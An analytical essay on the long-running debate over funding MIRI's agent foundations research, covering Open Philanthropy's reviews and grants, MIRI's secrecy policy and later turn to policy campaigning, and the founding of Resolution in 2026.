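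Cotton-Barratt admitted that he hadn't studied the reviews closely. He still thought that the right definition can sometimes make the answer to an important question extremely clear without much sophistication. He restated the disagreement as being about whether MIRI was building useful theory but explaining it badly, or not building anything useful. He tended to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly as a hedge, whereas Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI couldn't clearly explain why its work was valuable, the work might not have much value.

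This was a substantial concession. His objections to the wording and the choice of papers still stood, but he could no longer say that the reviewers had overlooked theory-building.

### Salamon's defence of work that outsiders cannot yet judge

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member who had worked there from 2008 to 2012, offered a reason to give its research the benefit of the doubt. In her account, research begins as a glimmer that one person can't put into words, then becomes an intuition that a few officemates share. Later, many people in the field read it but disagree about its value, and everyone recognises it as valuable only at the end. She took from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* the idea that a new field has no paradigm, meaning a settled view of its problems and standards, and that until it has one, nobody's work reaches the last stage. AI safety seemed to her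 to be such a field, so good research might go for years without convincing outsiders.

The argument weakens the evidence against MIRI without adding any in its favour. Salamon herself said that at each stage a good part of the work turns out to be a mirage. A donor who can't tell which part has a reason to support several approaches, but no particular reason to choose MIRI's.

Salamon also thought that young fields develop faster if researchers have secure funding and don't have to please evaluators. She thought pressure to be clear, among other influences, was unlikely to lead research in good directions. Cotton-Barratt disagreed. In his experience, when researchers try to explain something very clearly, they often discover that they don't understand it, and this improves the research.

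Salamon replied that a researcher under such pressure might do two different things. They might work hard to explain their current research and put it on firm foundations, which she supported. Or they might choose research because it will be easy to explain afterwards, which has some merit but can also put people off ambitious problems that might take years to become clear. Cotton-Barratt agreed with the distinction. Salamon pointed out that funders would find it hard to apply, because they can most easily observe whether the research makes sense to them.

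Salamon guessed that MIRI spent about half its research effort making its work clear. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this effort was much too small or badly directed. He thought MIRI's researchers explained new results more carefully than the foundations beneath them, and sometimes wrote to persuade readers when they should have shown where the work might not apply. If an assumption really rested on a "slightly incoherent intuition", he wanted them to write that down so that others could examine it. Another commenter, who had attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory, could describe one of its ideas at a party but got lost trying to write it up, and thought much of what MIRI knew was "folklore" of this kind.

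MIRI's poor explanations make Cotton-Barratt's charitable reading more plausible, because good ideas explained badly would still produce obscure papers. They also left donors relying on private conversations like the ones he had had. The commenter Girish Sastry observed that this was a weakness for an organisation that depended on public fundraising.

### Dewey's reasons for doubt

In a 2017 essay on the EA Forum, Dewey set out his own view of "highly reliable agent design", the part of MIRI's work that aims at a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. He found the case for it hard to pin down, and settled on a simple version that he had worked out with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. The argument is that advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may at some point lose the ability to intervene. Designers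 who lack a satisfying account of reasoning will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they should understand the basics first.

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the systems people actually built. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, had inspired some machine learning researchers but had not been used this way.

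Dewey also thought that a very promising approach would have won more support from AI researchers, and he considered whether MIRI's unusual style might explain why it hadn't. Few professional philosophers advocated MIRI's decision theory, yet he believed it was good work, largely because the few he knew to have examined it seriously thought so. He knew of no comparable group who had studied highly reliable agent design and admired it. Researchers at Berkeley had also taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction. Prejudice against MIRI was therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

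Finally, Dewey thought it would be better to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Following Christiano, he argued that such a system would not need a perfect grasp of human values. A rough grasp would be enough for it to recognise that people don't want to be killed or manipulated, and that it should ask when unsure. If it kept asking, it could gradually correct its other mistakes.

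Dewey thought a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the alternatives. Soares replied that he did not expect most flaws to cause a catastrophe, because a flawed system would more likely fail to work or be obviously misaligned. He was worried about early choices that are hard to undo. For example, the designers of the C programming language chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later.

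Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough reason to continue some of this research, because few others would fund or do it. He also agreed with Cotton-Barratt that MIRI could expand with more money, whereas most technical safety work also needed scarce staff time. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether its approach had promise, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

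### The $3.75 million grant

In October 2017, a few months later, Open Philanthropy did pay for growth, recommending $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual sum it had declined to give in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and depended on other donors providing the rest.

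Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. It did not name the reviewer, who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

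Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a "much more robust" case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work. A funder can reasonably pay for such a chance while expecting the research to fail. When Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, it still saw the basic pros and cons in much the same way.

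Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. He conceded, and Shulman directed the money to MIRI.

On 21 February 2018 a commenter under Cotton-Barratt's post complained about the grant. It was more than seven times the size of the first, but Open Philanthropy had explained it only briefly and relied on a single anonymous expert. Logical induction had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. When the commenter asked for the reasons behind the decision, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The commenter thought research groups should compete in an open call judged by a panel of experts.

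Open Philanthropy also had its 2016 review to draw on, and it said it would not generally make such a grant on one expert's opinion alone. Anonymous reviewers are normal in academia. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews, so readers could see which criticisms concerned the proofs and which concerned safety. In 2017 they could not tell whether the new reviewer thought logical induction would help make AI safe or simply admired it as mathematics.

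### The remaining cruxes

The disagreement about deep learning went beyond whether it would lead to advanced AI. Soares agreed with the advisers that, by default, people would probably lack a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He thought they differed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. If it could not, and deep learning soon led to advanced AI, even excellent work on agent foundations would probably arrive too late or have nothing to apply to. This is also a problem for Cotton-Barratt's portfolio argument, because an agenda adds little to a portfolio if it has almost no chance of applying.

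How to judge unclear work depends partly on how often the researcher's obscure ideas have turned out well. MIRI had taken more than a year to convince Cotton-Barratt that decision theory mattered, and logical induction later won over at least one outside expert. Dewey gave MIRI credit for its record of thinking about AI risk, but he also asked whether qualified people who had studied this particular research were impressed by it, and most of those he had consulted were not. Dewey's question is the better test for a donor, because the answer can count against a research group as well as for it.

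Dewey and Cotton-Barratt both valued variety in research but disagreed about how much variety the field needed. Dewey thought MIRI was already large enough to sustain its approach and find out whether it had promise. Cotton-Barratt expected research based on machine learning to grow so much that MIRI would have to grow too. A donor could accept Dewey's estimate of 10% and still donate to MIRI, as Cotton-Barratt did, if they thought its next few researchers would add something the first seven could not.

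## How the argument's premises fared from 2017 to 2026

MIRI changed course several times in the decade after Cotton-Barratt's donation:

- Early 2017: MIRI begins new lines of research and keeps them private.
- 2018: It extends this secrecy to most of its research.
- December 2020: It announces that the research begun in 2017 has largely failed.
- Early 2024: After a year of moving that way, it makes policy and public communication its main work.
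- June 2024: Its agent foundations team leaves.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish a book calling for a halt to the race to superintelligence.
- 2026: Several former members of the team restart agent foundations research at another nonprofit.

### Clearer explanation

Cotton-Barratt gave partly because MIRI seemed to be putting more effort into explaining its work, but within months MIRI was planning to reveal less of it. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its researchers were starting exploratory work that might also help people build more capable AI, and would keep it private until at least late 2017. MIRI wanted to lower the risk of hastening advanced AI and to spare researchers from weighing the dangers of publishing each new result. It still planned some accessible overviews of its public research, but it had reduced its general outreach to AI researchers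 after the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Cotton-Barratt had seen as an encouraging sign that the field was growing.

Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. He wrote that MIRI's senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why, and that trying to do so was no longer a priority.

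One of his reasons was that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight will lead. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers any faster, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery like that. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to developing machine learning programs that can. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment might resemble either one. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep everything private.

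Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to express an understanding of electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later put into a few equations. The comparison is a poor argument for secrecy, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. Soares called this kind of research "deconfusion", meaning that it lets people think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense, which is close to what Cotton-Barratt valued as theory-building.

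Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would make recruiting harder, reduce scientific criticism from outside, and leave donors less able to tell whether MIRI's work deserved support. He thought faster research would make up for this. Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI from 2017 to 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secrecy instead seemed to slow research down significantly, because secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. People at MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but Demski never found out what that would be.

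MIRI nevertheless published its best explanatory work in the same year as the policy. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, presented the agent foundations agenda as several approaches to one difficulty. Theories of rational choice usually treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player looking down at a board. A real AI system is a small part of its environment. It also has to reason about itself, and some of its parts may work against each other. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), Gillen still recommended the paper as the best way to understand why people do this research. *Embedded Agency* did much of what Cotton-Barratt had asked for, since it explained the foundations and not just the latest results.

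MIRI's other public work that year was less impressive. Garrabrant had forecast progress in five areas on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI reported that the published results matched his forecasts in two areas and fell short in three, and he gave none of them more than a 2. He hadn't expected MIRI to keep so much private, so the scores are a poor measure of its research as a whole, but they better reflect what other researchers could build on, which was what Cotton-Barratt cared about.

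In 2024, MIRI made communication a priority again. It planned to produce mostly "101-level material" about the need to stop frontier AI development, but also wanted to keep talking to technical people who could hold its arguments to a high standard (MIRI, 2024). Cotton-Barratt had wanted MIRI to explain its research, but by then it was giving up most of that research.

### The machine learning agenda and its replacement

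Cotton-Barratt approved of the direction MIRI was moving in, and MIRI's largest recent change was its machine learning agenda. But when he published his post, Jessica Taylor, who officially led the agenda, was mostly working on other things. She had spent part of September 2016 on logical induction, and part of November and December trying to understand why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She later acknowledged that this had made the official story "somewhat misleading".

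Taylor had some concrete ideas about how a classifier could recognise unclear cases and refer them to a person, but in retrospect they looked like a dead end. She and her colleagues came to understand the other problems only slightly better, and their understanding was still vague.

She thought this was mainly because the problems were so hard. She had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. The researchers who worked on logical uncertainty had started with a strong intuition that a solution should exist and a clearer idea of what a good one would look like. By contrast, nobody knew how to state mathematically the problem of giving a system goals about the world and not just its sensors, so there was no theorem to try to prove.

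Taylor also became less keen on choosing research that outsiders would find easy to understand. She thought outsiders were worse at telling good alignment research from bad, so trying to please them would favour bad research. Salamon shared this worry, which Cotton-Barratt had only partly accepted.

By July 2017, Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left MIRI and four full-time researchers had joined (MIRI 2017). Few others at MIRI had Taylor's practical experience with machine learning, so her departure made the agenda harder to revive.

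MIRI's new research went in almost the opposite direction, seeking an alternative to gradient descent that would be as broadly useful but understandable from the start. Gradient descent, the method by which modern AI systems learn, adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors a little. The resulting network can work well even though nobody understands how. MIRI's research required a lot of software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, so MIRI began hiring engineers as well as mathematicians. Soares warned that the new methods would not be able to do tasks like classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

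MIRI (2020) announced that this research had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. He didn't know whether the cause was the way MIRI had carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI had published almost none of the technical details, so outsiders couldn't tell either, and could learn little from several years of effort.

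The verdict did not cover agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI described two recent pieces of public work on the subject as its most interesting of the year. Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as dependent on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses.

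The failure was still some evidence against agent foundations, because Soares had described the newer research as tackling the same kind of problem from other angles. He had also written that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the newer research either.

### The turn to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better research plan but found none it wanted to commit to. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He began by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) called the announcement "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke".

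In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in a *TIME* article that was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. That December, Malo Bourgon, who was becoming MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that a senator opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

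In 2024, Stewart, a member of MIRI's communications team, wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Its top priority was now public communication and policy change. It also started a technical governance team to study how regulation could work in practice.

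The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's work but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored it, increasingly doubted that such research would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI considered keeping the team as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways. MIRI's leaders had moved close to the position on timing that Open Philanthropy's advisers held in 2016.

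A reader of the announcement objected that a pause is useful because it gives people time to do something, so MIRI should want this research to continue. Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations, though he thought it was good that the field existed. The reader's objection was reasonable, because a long pause would remove the shortage of time that had made MIRI give up on the team.

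The campaign's largest project was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose publication MIRI announced in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that journalists were often polarised, and that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. MIRI had also published a draft international agreement and was still supporting "a small amount" of alignment research. In 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos and had started a news and analysis channel, *AI StopWatch*.

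The campaign may well be more valuable than the research it replaced, but Cotton-Barratt's main reasons for giving concerned research. A donor who knew in 2016 that MIRI would become a campaigning organisation would have needed a different argument for supporting it.

### The need for money

Cotton-Barratt thought more money would probably lead to more work at MIRI within a year. In 2017 MIRI raised about $5.8 million, two and a half times its 2016 income, with 42% of the total in cryptocurrency. An investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave $1.01 million, the largest donation MIRI had ever received. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant also began that year, and MIRI passed the highest target of its December fundraiser.

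MIRI's research grew more slowly than its funding. It had budgeted at least $2.1 million for 2017, but in December MIRI (2017) expected to spend only about $1.9 million, up from $1.73 million in 2016. The team grew less than planned because so many researchers had left. MIRI had hired several people, so Cotton-Barratt's prediction was not entirely wrong, but by the end of 2017 it had far more money than it could quickly turn into research. MIRI suggested that this might be a better year than usual for its long-time supporters to consider other projects, although it knew of none where an extra dollar would do more good.

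MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, nearly $1 million more than it had first projected. The extra spending included nine research interns, a series of workshops for computer scientists and about $300,000 in costs for a new office. Yet MIRI added only three research staff that year, and it now expected to hire six to eight people by the end of 2019 instead of its target of ten.

Soares wrote in 2018 that funding was still something of a bottleneck, but less of one than before. He gave this as one reason MIRI could now keep its research private, which meant no longer explaining that work to donors.

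MIRI's spending rose above $7.4 million in 2020, more than four times the 2016 figure, partly because it moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy contributed $4.38 million that year. MIRI ran no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, and at the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It didn't know whether the donors who had funded its research would also fund its campaign.

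MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target, raising $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, these donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, which it had expected to be $10 million without new donations. Its central budget estimate for 2026 was $8 million, so it could run for more than three years without raising more.

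The later windfalls suggest that Cotton-Barratt's donation had its main effect within about a year, because after that MIRI could have paid for the same work from other sources. MIRI may still have had a use for the money when he gave it, and nobody in November 2016 could have counted on a cryptocurrency boom.

### Variety and long-term work

Cotton-Barratt expected machine learning approaches to dominate AI safety and leave long-term theoretical work short of support. The experience of MIRI's former researchers suggests he was largely right. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue his research much as before, but a month after losing his job he had found no new funding and was asking readers to support the work through Patreon. He had also lost much of the first half of 2024 to discussions about the team's future, and then to grant and job applications.

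Funding for other kinds of alignment research was growing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched an international fund for such work in July 2025 with over £15 million, and had increased it to £27 million by the time it announced the first 60 grants.

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from UK AISI and the alignment theory group Timaeus had formed a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. Its agent foundations team consists of Kaarel Hänni and four people who had worked at MIRI: Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Jeremy Gillen. They are studying what concepts are, when one intelligent agent can trust another, and whether game theory could have better foundations. Gillen listed logical induction and reflective oracles among the earlier results they want to build on.

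Resolution's plan closely resembles the portfolio Cotton-Barratt wanted. Resolution describes its research as a set of theoretical and experimental bets, all of which could fail, and hopes that partial success with one will fill gaps in another. It believes that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Its founders stand to benefit if others accept this view, but Cotton-Barratt did predict such a narrowing. They also write that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions", which is close to Cotton-Barratt's defence of MIRI's papers.

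Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Resolution's only funder so far. Resolution received $108 million, and another $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant funds a whole portfolio, of which agent foundations is one part, so it doesn't mean Coefficient now shares Cotton-Barratt's opinion of MIRI's research. But the researchers who lost their place at MIRI for lack of time now have a well-funded employer.

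Agent foundations researchers may still run out of time. Deep-learning systems can now run experiments as coding agents, and an internal OpenAI model has disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a central problem in discrete geometry. Transformative AI by 2036 looks far more likely than it did in 2016. Open Philanthropy's advisers had especially little hope for agent foundations if it arrived that soon.

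The same progress might speed up the research, and this was one reason the team joined Resolution, which plans to automate as much alignment work as it can, though Gillen was unsure how much it would help. Gillen expects agent foundations, like most safety research, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks efforts to delay it are generally more important.
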